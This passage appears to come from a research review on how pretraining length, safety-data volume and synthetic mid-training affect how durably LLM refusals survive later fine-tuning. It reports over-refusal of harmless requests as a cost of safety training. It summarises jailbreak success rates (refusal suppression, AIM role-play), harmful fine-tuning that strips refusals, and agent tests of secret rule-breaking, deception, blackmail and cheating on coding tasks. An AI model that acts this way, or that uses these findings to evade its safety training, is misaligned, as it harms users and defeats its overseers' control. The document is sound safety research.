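The model saw no new text between 2 and 3 trillion tokens, so k stayed the same if dataset size counts only distinct text, but rose by half if it includes repeats. The planned learning rate fell by about 70% over the same period. The actual rates may have differed, because this training run had faults in its learning-rate scheduler and data loading. Zhang and colleagues later fixed these faults and trained a new version from scratch, but only for 2 trillion tokens, so the checkpoints beyond that point must come from the faulty run.

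The first three checkpoints in the table provide better evidence. Ji and colleagues tested them on film reviews and again found that rebound grew with pretraining. Between the first and third, the number of training tokens rose tenfold, and nearly all the added text was new, while the planned learning rate fell by only about a fifth. However, a model trained on only 0.1 trillion tokens is also much weaker and may learn more slowly from any fine-tuning.

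### Overtraining as a rival explanation

Longer pretraining might also make a model's behavior easier to disrupt in general, without pulling it toward any particular behavior. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. But after both were fine-tuned on the same instruction data, it scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. They saw no such decline in OLMo-7B when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

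These checkpoints had the same problem as TinyLlama's, since each came from a different point in the learning-rate schedule. To remove it, the researchers trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then either fine-tuned the models or added random noise to their weights. The same fine-tuning or noise worsened web-text prediction more in models that had been pretrained longer.

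The researchers explain this with a simplified network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Each additional pattern improves the network's predictions but also makes them more vulnerable to noise. Weaker patterns improve the predictions less, so eventually the added damage from noise outweighs the benefit.

If a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring, as elasticity suggests, more pretraining should make pretraining knowledge harder to disturb. Springer and colleagues found that it became easier to disturb, as the overtraining explanation predicts. For safety training, though, both explanations can predict that more pretraining lets later fine-tuning disrupt it faster, since overtraining may make all of a model's weights more sensitive. The TinyLlama results therefore can't show which explanation is right.

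The number of tokens may not be the main cause of this sensitivity either. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute much of it to lowering the learning rate. They measured sharpness, or how strongly a model's predictions change when its weights move slightly. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, two open models whose developers held the learning rate steady for most of training, sharpness stayed flat and then jumped when the rate came down. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They note that this correlation doesn't prove cause. But if they are right, TinyLlama's later checkpoints could have rebounded faster because of their lower learning rates.

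Experiments that change how a model trains on the same number of tokens support this view. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for small changes to the weights:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × sharpness in that direction

Researchers pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens in two ways, once with a standard optimizer and once with a method that favors weights where small changes affect the loss less. After both models had learned a coding dataset equally well, the loss on pretraining text had risen by 0.5 for the standard model and 0.1 for the other. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter period of lowering the rate at the end also reduced this forgetting. Applying the second method for only 50 billion tokens to a 1-billion-parameter model that had already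 trained on 4 trillion reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on math.

Fine-tuning can therefore disturb one model much more than another with the same amount of pretraining. The amount still seems to matter, because the gap between the two methods widened as Watts and colleagues increased the number of tokens.

None of these overtraining studies measured refusals. They tested whether fine-tuning damages what a model learned in pretraining, but the safety problem is that later training damages what it learned in safety training. A less sensitive base model might keep more of its safety training, but it might also keep more of its earlier habit of answering harmful requests. To find out, researchers could pretrain models on different amounts of new text with the same final learning rate, give them identical safety training, and compare how quickly later training undoes it.

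## What happens when the amount of safety data is varied

Varying the amount of safety data takes much less compute than varying pretraining, and many researchers have done it. A few hundred to a few thousand examples are usually enough to make a model refuse ordinary harmful requests. Resistance to jailbreaks can keep improving with tens of thousands more. It is much less clear whether extra data makes safety harder to remove by fine-tuning, because the few researchers who have measured this compared fairly similar amounts of data.

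### Refusing ordinary requests

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, usually a refusal. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer without significantly reducing their performance on standard benchmarks.

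In *SafeMol* (2026), which describes safety training for a chemistry model, the attack success rate also began to level off early, at about 2,000 safety samples, or 0.14% of the model's original training corpus. That is perhaps four times as many examples as Bianchi and colleagues needed, but only about a twentieth of their share. The models and tests were very different, so this is only weak evidence that the number of examples matters more than their share for ordinary requests.

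The Allen Institute for AI left all 110,983 safety examples out of Tülu 3's SFT data, and the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The model may have stayed fairly safe because the general data also contain refusals. The institute compared only these two amounts of safety data, so the score could have levelled off at 2,000 examples or at 100,000.

General data can also make a model less safe. When the institute kept the safety data but left out a set of real chatbot conversations, Tülu 3's safety score rose to 95.2. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a more deliberate way to filter training data for safety. After ordinary training, an automated search for jailbreak strings succeeded 47.7% of the time against Qwen 3 1.7B. Training on the filtered data cut the success rate to 37.0%, while removing examples at random didn't help.

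The training method can matter more than the number of examples. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report that training on about 28,400 preference pairs failed to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model safe. They then used SFT on 1,539 refusals and about 2,000 helpful answers, which raised the model's refusal rate on 218 new harmful requests from at most 3% to 97.2%. In an earlier attempt, preference tuning taught a related model to rank the refusal above the harmful answer almost perfectly, but the model refused none of 16 test requests. Preference tuning can make a refusal more likely relative to another response without making it the response the model writes.

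### Resisting jailbreaks

Models have more room to improve on jailbreaks than on ordinary requests. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta added up to about 100,000 safety examples to a fixed set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples. As it added more, the average safety score on risky and adversarial prompts rose and the worst responses gradually disappeared.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, covered a wider range, from 100 to 63,094 preference pairs. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already refused most direct harmful requests. They compared a large raw dataset with a filtered subset of 5,406 pairs, each with one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe response. They tested the model with refusal suppression, a jailbreak that tells it not to use the usual refusal phrases. The jailbreak succeeded 34.9% of the time before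 the training. The last column gives the number of weight updates, estimated from the batch size of 256 and the two passes over the data.

| Preference pairs | ASR, raw pairs | ASR, filtered pairs | Approximate updates |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% | 2 |
| 200 | 34.7% | 33.5% | 2 |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% | 8 |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% | 16 |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% | 40 |
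| 10,000 | 19.8% | – | 80 |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – | 160 |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – | 310 |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – | 490 |

With raw data, each doubling beyond 5,000 pairs still cut the attack success rate by roughly 4 points, up to the largest amount tested. The rate fell much faster with filtered data, and 2,000 filtered pairs worked about as well as 40,000 raw ones.

Guan and colleagues caution that larger sets also meant more training steps and more compute. This matters most for the smallest sets. A set of 100 or 200 pairs fits into one batch, so the model's weights were updated only about twice. Both curves may start flat only because two updates do very little. But extra steps can't explain why the filtered pairs worked better, since 5,406 of them beat the full raw set with less than a tenth of the updates.

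The filtered pairs make up 8.6% of the raw set, so a random sample of 5,000 raw pairs would include about 430 of them. Training on that sample gave an attack success rate of 25.0%, close to the 28.8% for 500 filtered pairs alone, so the other raw pairs may have contributed little. In the full raw set, they even seem to have made the training less effective, because the rate was still 9.9% although the set included all the filtered pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with a rate of 12.5% after training on the full raw set and 0% after training on the filtered pairs. Ranking these models by their share of safety examples would therefore place the less safe ones above the safer ones.

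An earlier experiment also found that jailbreak resistance takes more data. In 2024, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 150,000 general examples and varying amounts of synthetic safety data. Adding 2,000 safety items helped a great deal, but the model needed up to 60,000 to score above 95% on a combined measure of refusing harmful requests, including jailbreaks, and answering harmless ones. The kind of data also mattered. When the safety data contained only direct requests, jailbreaks from the researchers' own test set succeeded 57.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% when it contained the full mixture.

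*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding more safety data soon stopped helping much, even against jailbreaks. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The researchers took the experts that successful jailbreaks activated most and retrained them on those jailbreaks paired with refusals. In most settings, training on a quarter to a half of the available jailbreaks protected the models about as well as training on all of them.

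However, the full set drew on only about 420 harmful requests. A plateau over a fourfold range in such a small dataset is a poor guide to what 100 times as much data would do. Variety again mattered, since training on one type of jailbreak left the models partly vulnerable to other types, and mixing the types largely fixed this.

### The cost in over-refusal

Safety data can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on too many safety examples rejected questions such as how to kill weeds. Meta also found that false refusals rose with the amount of safety data. They were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data, but much more common on 210 harmless prompts written to look harmful, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

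*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes the refusal of harmless requests to the words they share with harmful ones. Stronger safety training often makes a model refuse a wider range of requests, including harmless ones that contain the same trigger words. But the effect varies by type of request. In *SafeMol*, adding safety data led the model to refuse fewer harmless questions about hazardous molecules but more requests for safe experimental procedures.

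Menezes and colleagues varied the share of refusal examples in the training mix while keeping their number fixed at 1,539. Raising general data from 10% to 60% of the mix cut the refusals' share from about 76% to 34%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% when general data reached half the mix, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused all 16 harmful test requests with up to 30% general data, and 14 or 15 of them with more.

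So over-refusal seems to depend heavily on the share of refusals in the training data, while refusing harmful requests depends more on the number of refusals. But the researchers trained only one model per mix and tested over-refusal on just 34 requests, so the rise at the end could be noise.

Another 2024 experiment compared training mixes with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data on a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. The 15% and 100% mixes both had about 5,500 safety examples, but the 15% mix also had 30,000 general ones. Training on the 15% mix still cut harmful answers by more than half, even though most of its examples weren't about safety. The best model trained on that mix also beat the original model in 71% of comparisons on general questions.

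The form of the responses in the safety data also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) increased its safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples. At every size, models trained only to explain what was wrong with a request refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements.

Which weights are updated can matter even more. When Liang and colleagues updated every weight instead of only the selected experts, over-refusal was 38 to 88 percentage points higher. A developer who can't add more safety data without causing over-refusal may still be able to improve safety by changing the training method.

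### One safe example after harmful fine-tuning

It can take very little data to restore refusals that harmful fine-tuning has removed. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned several safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples and then trained each on a single safe one for ten passes. The safe example was a question about bypassing system security checks, answered with a short refusal. These are the attack success rates for direct harmful requests:

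| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one safe example |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The method also worked after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. The models kept their skills at tasks such as math and writing database queries, so they hadn't started refusing everything. OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples, so Zhang and colleagues used ten safety examples for GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on database queries had raised its attack success rate to 12.4%, and the ten safety examples brought it back to zero.

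The choice of safe example affected the results, and the researchers used a search method to pick theirs from 256 candidates. On a version of Llama 2 with an attack success rate of 95.2%, general refusals lowered the rate to between 0% and 0.3%, while a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4% and one about financial advice to 15.2%. Adding more safe examples improved safety only a little further and noticeably reduced the models' performance on their other tasks.

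Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the weights. The gradient from one general refusal pointed in nearly the same directions as the average gradient from the full safety set. Depending on the model, 20 directions accounted for 86–95% of its strength. If most refusals change the weights in the same way, more examples add little to the first.

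This could mean that harmful fine-tuning masks safety training without erasing it. One question about security checks can't teach a model to recognize hundreds of other harmful requests, so the model must already have had that ability. Mistral and Qwen also returned to roughly their own original rates instead of a common level, as one would expect if the example revived each model's earlier training. Huang and colleagues' finding that reversed safety training leaves a lasting trace also supports this explanation.

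But the ability to recognize harmful requests could come from pretraining, which includes plenty of text about what is illegal or dangerous. In that case, the safe example may have taught the model a new, very simple rule for responding to such requests. These results can't separate the two explanations, because every model had received safety training before the harmful fine-tuning.

A better test would give the same example to a model that follows instructions but has never had safety training. If the example worked equally well there, the evidence for masking would be much weaker. Bianchi and colleagues needed a few hundred safety examples for models trained only on general instructions, which seems to support masking. However, they mixed those examples with 20,000 general ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models trained only on safety data at that stage.

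Even if masking is the right explanation, the safety is still shallow, because ten harmful examples can remove refusals and one safe example can restore them. More safety data might improve a model's judgment about which requests are harmful without making its refusals any harder to remove.

### Why success on ordinary requests doesn't settle robustness

A test of ordinary harmful requests tells us little once a model refuses nearly all of them. Suppose one model complies with 1 harmful request in 1,000 and another with 1 in a million. Both would probably score 0% on a test of 300 requests, although it might take much more training to make the second model comply. A graph of compliance against the amount of safety data would look flat even if extra data were still making refusals firmer.

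Guan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the 5,406 filtered pairs and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 harmless instructions. Their results show how much an ordinary test can miss. AIM is a jailbreak that hides the request inside a role-play.

| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Before harmless fine-tuning | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct requests | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Refusal suppression | 4.8% | 13.1% |
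| AIM role-play | 6.7% | 86.9% |

A developer who tested only direct requests would have seen almost no loss of safety. The damage also varied between models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIM's success rate rose only from 0% to 2.9%. Guan and colleagues tested later fine-tuning with only one amount of safety data, so their long scaling curve describes resistance to a jailbreak and doesn't show whether more pairs would have helped safety survive that fine-tuning.

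The relevant experiments had conflicting results. After later fine-tuning, models given more safety training were safer in the *LoX* experiments, no safer in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and less safe in Ji and colleagues'.

### The missing experiment

A proper test of the quantity argument would vary the amount of safety data over several orders of magnitude, keep compute and the kind of safety training fixed, and measure how much training it takes to remove the resulting safety behavior. None of the experiments above does all of this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) is a useful example of the controls needed, although it compares kinds of safety training rather than amounts. OpenAI trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, so only the kind differed.

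Researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model on 2 million SFT examples each. Half would be the same general examples in every run. The other half would contain 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million safety examples, with more general data making up the rest, so the safety share would range from 0.005% to 50%. Since refusals are usually short, researchers would need to match the runs by the number of tokens that carry loss. They would also need to draw every safety set from the same source, so that larger sets weren't of lower quality, and spread the safety examples evenly through training, so that none had the advantage of coming last.

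Training runs that vary the amount of safety data would change both the number of distinct examples and how often the model is trained to refuse. A second group of runs could separate the two effects by repeating the smaller datasets until every model had seen the same number of safety examples, counting repeats. If 1,000 examples repeated 100 times protected a model as well as 100,000 different ones, the amount of refusal training would matter more than the variety of examples.

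The experiment would mainly measure how many harmful examples and training steps it takes to raise the attack success rate to, say, 50%. The researchers should use the learning rate that works best for the attacker in each case, because a model can seem robust when the attack is badly tuned. They should count an attack only if the model keeps its general ability, as Hossain and colleagues did. Separate tests would cover jailbreaks, harmless fine-tuning and over-refusal.

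Compute shouldn't be an obstacle. For a model with 7 billion parameters and examples averaging 1,000 tokens, each run would take about 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training on each of the five amounts three times would take about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.5% of the compute needed to pretrain such a model on 5.9 trillion tokens. The parallel runs would roughly double that. Collecting a million varied safety examples of consistent quality might be harder, and most of them would probably be synthetic.

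If the strongest form of the quantity argument is right, safety training with ten times as much data should take about ten times as many training steps to remove. If each tenfold increase in data only added a fixed number of steps, more data would help, but a developer would soon be unable to afford enough of it. If adding data beyond a few thousand examples made no difference, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

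Even if models became much harder to attack as safety data increased, that wouldn't show whether the number of safety examples or their share of all training was responsible. To find out, researchers could repeat the experiment on a base model pretrained on ten times as much text. If the share is responsible, that model would need ten times as much safety data to be equally hard to attack.

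## Raising the volume with synthetic data before post-training

Language models can write far more safety data than human labelers can. Developers can train a model on this data before post-training, when a few billion extra tokens add little to the total. Models trained this way are safer, and much of the gain can survive later training on harmless data. But the amount of synthetic data explains little about which methods work. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, the smallest corpus gave the best results. The largest corpus tested so far did little to protect a model from harmful fine-tuning.

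### How models write the data

One method is to rewrite existing text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrite the milder ones to keep the facts but explain the harm. For example, a bare listing for a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten text came to over 100 billion tokens. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. A model then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

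The researchers also scattered a warning token through harmful text. At each step of generating an answer, their decoding method, SafeBeam, drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token.

Tice and colleagues instead had six models write new documents. They started from 2,671 questions in which an AI must choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The models wrote news articles, lecture transcripts, film plots and other texts about AIs in similar situations. For each question, they produced about 2,800 documents in which the AI behaves well and about as many in which it behaves badly, for a total of nearly 15 million documents, or 11 billion tokens. One person writing 1,000 words an hour full time would need about 4,000 years to write that much.

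A developer can also generate synthetic documents from its own rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Chloe Li, Price and colleagues (2026) used documents derived from a model specification to improve how later alignment training generalizes. Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution and Baines and colleagues' documents about a shipping charter are similar.

Li and colleagues used a small classifier to assess the safety of each short passage in their pretraining text, then inserted its verdicts into the text. This added hundreds of millions of verdicts to a corpus of 100 billion tokens.

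Little of this data counts as safety training under the narrow definition, but it greatly raises the safety share under the wide one. Tice and colleagues' documents made up about 1% of all training before post-training, compared with roughly 0.003% for Olmo 3's safety examples.

### Safety mid-training, step by step

Zhao and colleagues wanted to teach a way of reasoning that applies to harmful and harmless requests alike. Their method has five steps:

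1. **Collect prompts.** The pool has about 185,000 prompts from public datasets. About 77% are harmless, including math problems and general instructions. The other 23% are harmful, and a quarter of those use a jailbreak. Each prompt comes with a reference answer and some background facts.
2. **Write a document.** The base model writes a short document about each prompt under seven headings: task, core goal, relevant knowledge, key constraints, possible consequences, best feasible path and verification. For a jailbreak meant to steal login details, the document describes the harm to privacy and suggests helping with legitimate account recovery.
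3. **Write the reasoning.** The same model writes a reasoning trace and an answer. The trace covers what the user wants, which facts matter and what would happen if the model answered.
4. **Filter the results.** A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judges each document and trace. To be kept, a text must pass a list of checks and score at least 4 out of 5 for quality. If nothing passes, the base model tries again with the judge's feedback, for up to three rounds. About 92% of the traces passed the checks, but only 61% of the documents did on the first attempt.
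5. **Train on what is left.** The base model makes one pass over about 367,000 documents and traces, or roughly 200 million tokens, with the ordinary next-token loss.

Writing and filtering the data took three to five days on four GPUs for each model size. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on this data took nine hours.

The base model's data drew on outside knowledge from the reference answers and the judge, but it still worked better than data from a much stronger model. After SFT on equal numbers of safety and general examples, Qwen3-4B had an attack success rate of 5.5% when mid-trained on its own data and 9.2% when mid-trained on data written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

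The corpus has many tokens but covers only about 43,000 harmful requests, close to the 45,000 safety examples in Nemotron 3 Super's SFT data. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and the whole corpus adds less than 0.001% to that.

### How much safety survives harmless training

Safety mid-training cut the average attack success rate from 30.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 34.1% to 6.6% for Qwen3-4B, and from 25.4% to 4.9% for Qwen3-8B. The starting rates come from base models with no safety post-training, so the results after supervised fine-tuning are more informative.

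Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 examples that were all about safety, all general, or half of each. For comparison, they trained other copies of the base models on data from the two earlier pretraining studies before the same kinds of SFT. These are the attack success rates for Qwen3-4B:

| Training before SFT | Tokens | Half safety SFT | Safety-only SFT | General-only SFT |
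|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (SFT traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6) | – | 22.8% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| None (SFT traces from the model itself) | – | 10.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| Safety Pretraining data | 2.7 billion | 7.7% | 4.8% | 17.3% |
| Alignment Pretraining data | 1.3 billion | 7.3% | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| Safety mid-training | 0.2 billion | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.6% |

The last column is the best test of whether safety lasts. The model with safety mid-training rose from 6.6% before general-only SFT to 7.6% after it. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 4.9% to 5.1%, and the smallest model lost somewhat more safety, rising from 8.4% to 11.2%.

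The mid-trained model also remained safe after a short run of RL. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO on 5,000 prompts, either with a mix of safety and general prompts or with general prompts alone and no safety reward. Leaving out safety made the ordinary Qwen3-4B model 13.2 points less safe at the end of the run, but made the mid-trained model only 1.4 points less safe.

One reason for this persistence may be that the general-only SFT data still contained some safety reasoning. Like the mid-training traces, the SFT traces include reasoning about the consequences of answering. For example, one mid-training trace for a request about reducing food waste includes the observation that the request has no harmful use. Repeating this check on harmless requests may reinforce the reasoning the model needs for harmful ones.

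That can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage remained when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the SFT traces. Averaged over the three SFT mixes, the attack success rate with Sonnet's traces was 9.4% for the mid-trained Qwen3-4B and 26.2% for the ordinary model. The mid-trained model's rate with its own traces was 5.9%.

### Small gains that last

Maini and colleagues tested their method on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They measured the attack success rate after pretraining, again after instruction tuning that included refusals, and once more after fine-tuning on harmless math problems:

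| Model | Base model | After safety tuning | After math fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, includes the effect of SafeBeam, a special decoding method. Without it, Maini and colleagues reduced the rate to 23.0%.

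An obvious objection is that ordinary safety tuning achieved a much larger reduction with far less data. It cut the standard model's rate by a factor of 28, from 44.1% to 1.6%, while safety pretraining used 100 billion tokens of rewritten text and cut the base model's rate by a factor of only 1.5.

But the math fine-tuning erased most of the large gain from safety tuning, and the standard model nearly returned to its original rate. The smaller gain from safety pretraining remained, with a gap between the two models of 15.3 points before any post-training and 15.8 points at the end. Safety pretraining lowered the rate to which the model returned, but it did little to make the later safety tuning last.

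One would expect this if models tend to return to their pretraining behavior. But the comparison is loose, because the base models had to complete harmful texts, while the tuned models had to answer harmful requests.

Tice and colleagues also found that the effects of earlier training lasted through post-training, although they didn't test refusals. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and measured how often each chose the worse of two actions. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut that rate from 45% to 9%. On 1,503 further questions, for which they had written no documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out most discussion of AI helped much less, lowering the rate to 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the second.

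All the models then went through the same SFT and preference tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the standard model still chose the worse action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. Adding the documents lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

### More tokens did not mean more safety

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the smallest corpus gave the best results, though it was less than a thirteenth the size of the Safety Pretraining data. After general-only SFT, models of all three sizes trained on either of the larger corpora were less safe than models that had no extra training and had learned from their own SFT traces.

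The data differed in more than size, so this doesn't mean that a smaller corpus is better. Much of Zhao and colleagues' corpus consists of requests and answers in chat format, like the tests. The other two contain a lot of web-style text, and Tice and colleagues' documents concern how AIs act in high-stakes situations, not users who ask for help with a crime. The SFT traces also came from different models. The comparison does show that the kind of data can matter more than a thirteenfold difference in amount.

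Better evidence comes from changing the amount within one method. Leaving out the structured documents and keeping only the reasoning traces cut Zhao and colleagues' corpus roughly in half, to about 105 million tokens. The average attack success rate after SFT hardly changed:

| Mid-training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning traces only | 9.9% | 5.5% | 4.2% |
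| Traces and documents | 9.2% | 5.9% | 3.9% |

The researchers also varied the share of harmful prompts while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The attack success rate stayed high with no harmful prompts and fell to zero with only harmful prompts. But the model trained on only harmful prompts also refused far more harmless requests and became less useful. A share of 25% gave the best balance. Over-refusal therefore limits how much of the mid-training data can be devoted to safety, as it does in SFT.

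Tice and colleagues saw similar signs that the amount of data wasn't decisive. They tried about 880 million tokens of fiction with kind and reliable AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The fiction worked much worse than their documents about specific dilemmas, perhaps because most of a novel is plot and scenery. The models also reached roughly their final rates early in mid-training, which suggests that far fewer documents might have been enough.

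When Maini and colleagues pretrained only on pages with a harm score of 0, the attack success rate after math fine-tuning rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten pages lowered it to 33.6%, the refusal dialogues to 25.1% and the moral articles to 23.0%. The model seems to have needed some exposure to harmful subjects, with the harm explained, to learn how to handle them.

### Separating timing from amount

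To separate the effects of timing and amount, researchers would have to give a model the same documents at different points in training, and few have done so.

Zhao and colleagues appear to have compared SFT and mid-training on the same reasoning traces. Using their traces for SFT left Qwen3-4B's rate at 22.8%, the same as ordinary SFT on Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces. Using them for mid-training cut the rate to 7.5%, and adding SFT afterwards brought it to 5.4%. Because the data were the same, the amount of text can't explain the difference between 22.8% and 7.5%.

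Timing can't easily explain it either, because both runs started from the same base model. The main difference was that mid-training computed the loss on every token and packed many examples together, while SFT computed it only on the response and kept the examples separate.

It is surprising that such changes would cut the rate by two-thirds. The 22.8% figure for SFT is also puzzling, because SFT on only about 10,000 of the model's own traces reached 10.8% in the main comparison. That set had a higher share of safety examples, but the result still suggests that SFT could do better than 22.8% with this kind of data.

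Tice and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of timing and amount. They added documents about well-behaved AIs throughout training, only during mid-training, or in a short extra stage after the base model was finished. The table shows how often each model chose the worse action. The last column is for post-trained models with no system prompt.

| When the documents came | Tokens of documents | Base model | After post-training |
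|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| During mid-training | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| After the base model was finished | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Adding the documents to a finished base model worked almost as well as adding 11 times as many throughout training. With the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two methods gave nearly equal results, at 9.4% and 9.3%. A full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, while the extra stage used 1 billion tokens, so a developer would have little reason to retrain from scratch.

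The two smaller doses had the same number of tokens but different results after post-training. The documents were about 1% of the data in mid-training but half of it in the extra stage, which came last. Their share of the data within a stage, or how late they appear, may therefore matter more than their total number. But each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between 24.2% and 15.2% could partly be chance.

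Two more runs would help complete the comparison. One would spread 500 million tokens of documents across all of pretraining, and the other would train a finished base model on all 5.5 billion. If the second run did no better than training the finished model on 500 million, the extra documents would have been unnecessary.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same data sources and interventions but started the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the pretraining tokens. With ordinary decoding, starting at 20% or 60% often made the models most robust, especially after harmless fine-tuning. Because a later start leaves fewer tokens for rewritten text and refusals, this result suggests that more of this material didn't reliably give more protection.

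The one exception was that models that started from the beginning were easier to steer toward safe answers with a safety-aware decoding method. Safe and harmful examples were also easier to tell apart from these models' internal activity. The models that started later still trained on safe-only text first, so Sam and colleagues' result is about when to introduce particular kinds of safety data, not about doing without them.

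Maini and colleagues also tried introducing their warning token only in fine-tuning. After the math training, the attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the token had been in the pretraining data. But the model pretrained with the token had seen it in far more text, so its lower rate could come from either the earlier training or the larger amount of data.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

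Results on a larger model were less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, and another on the same amount of their documents about badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had SFT and RL on math, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

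On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. They faded further as the tests became less like the documents:

- **Chat tests** covered compliance with the Model Spec, deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic, and blackmail, among other things. Both mid-trained copies did at least as well as the third. On most of these tests, it made little difference whether the AIs in the documents had behaved well or badly.
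- **Agent tests** included secretly breaking rules and cheating on coding tasks that had no honest solution. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

In both groups of tests, additional RL had a larger effect than the documents, even though none of it was for safety.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment a more prominent idea for the model without teaching it which way to behave. One result from Tice and colleagues fits this explanation. After post-training, their model with documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training chose the worse action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model. Learning what misbehavior looks like may have made it easier to discourage in post-training. But adding such documents only late in training made the post-trained model worse, so the explanation is incomplete.

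A defender of the quantity argument could reply that 340 million tokens were too few, a possibility OpenAI itself raises. Zhao and colleagues got lasting results with 200 million, but on smaller models and with tests much closer to their training data. Repeating OpenAI's experiment with several billion tokens and with other kinds of documents, such as explanations of a model's specification, would test this.

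### Harmful fine-tuning is a harder test

The evidence that synthetic data make safety last comes mostly from harmless later training on models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that Maini and colleagues released, on harmful data, mixing in about 30 of its original SFT examples as protection. The attack success rate rose above 75% for both SafeLM and a model with standard pretraining. With SafeBeam, SafeLM's rate was still above 60%. Pretraining on over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text had therefore given SafeLM little protection against this attack.

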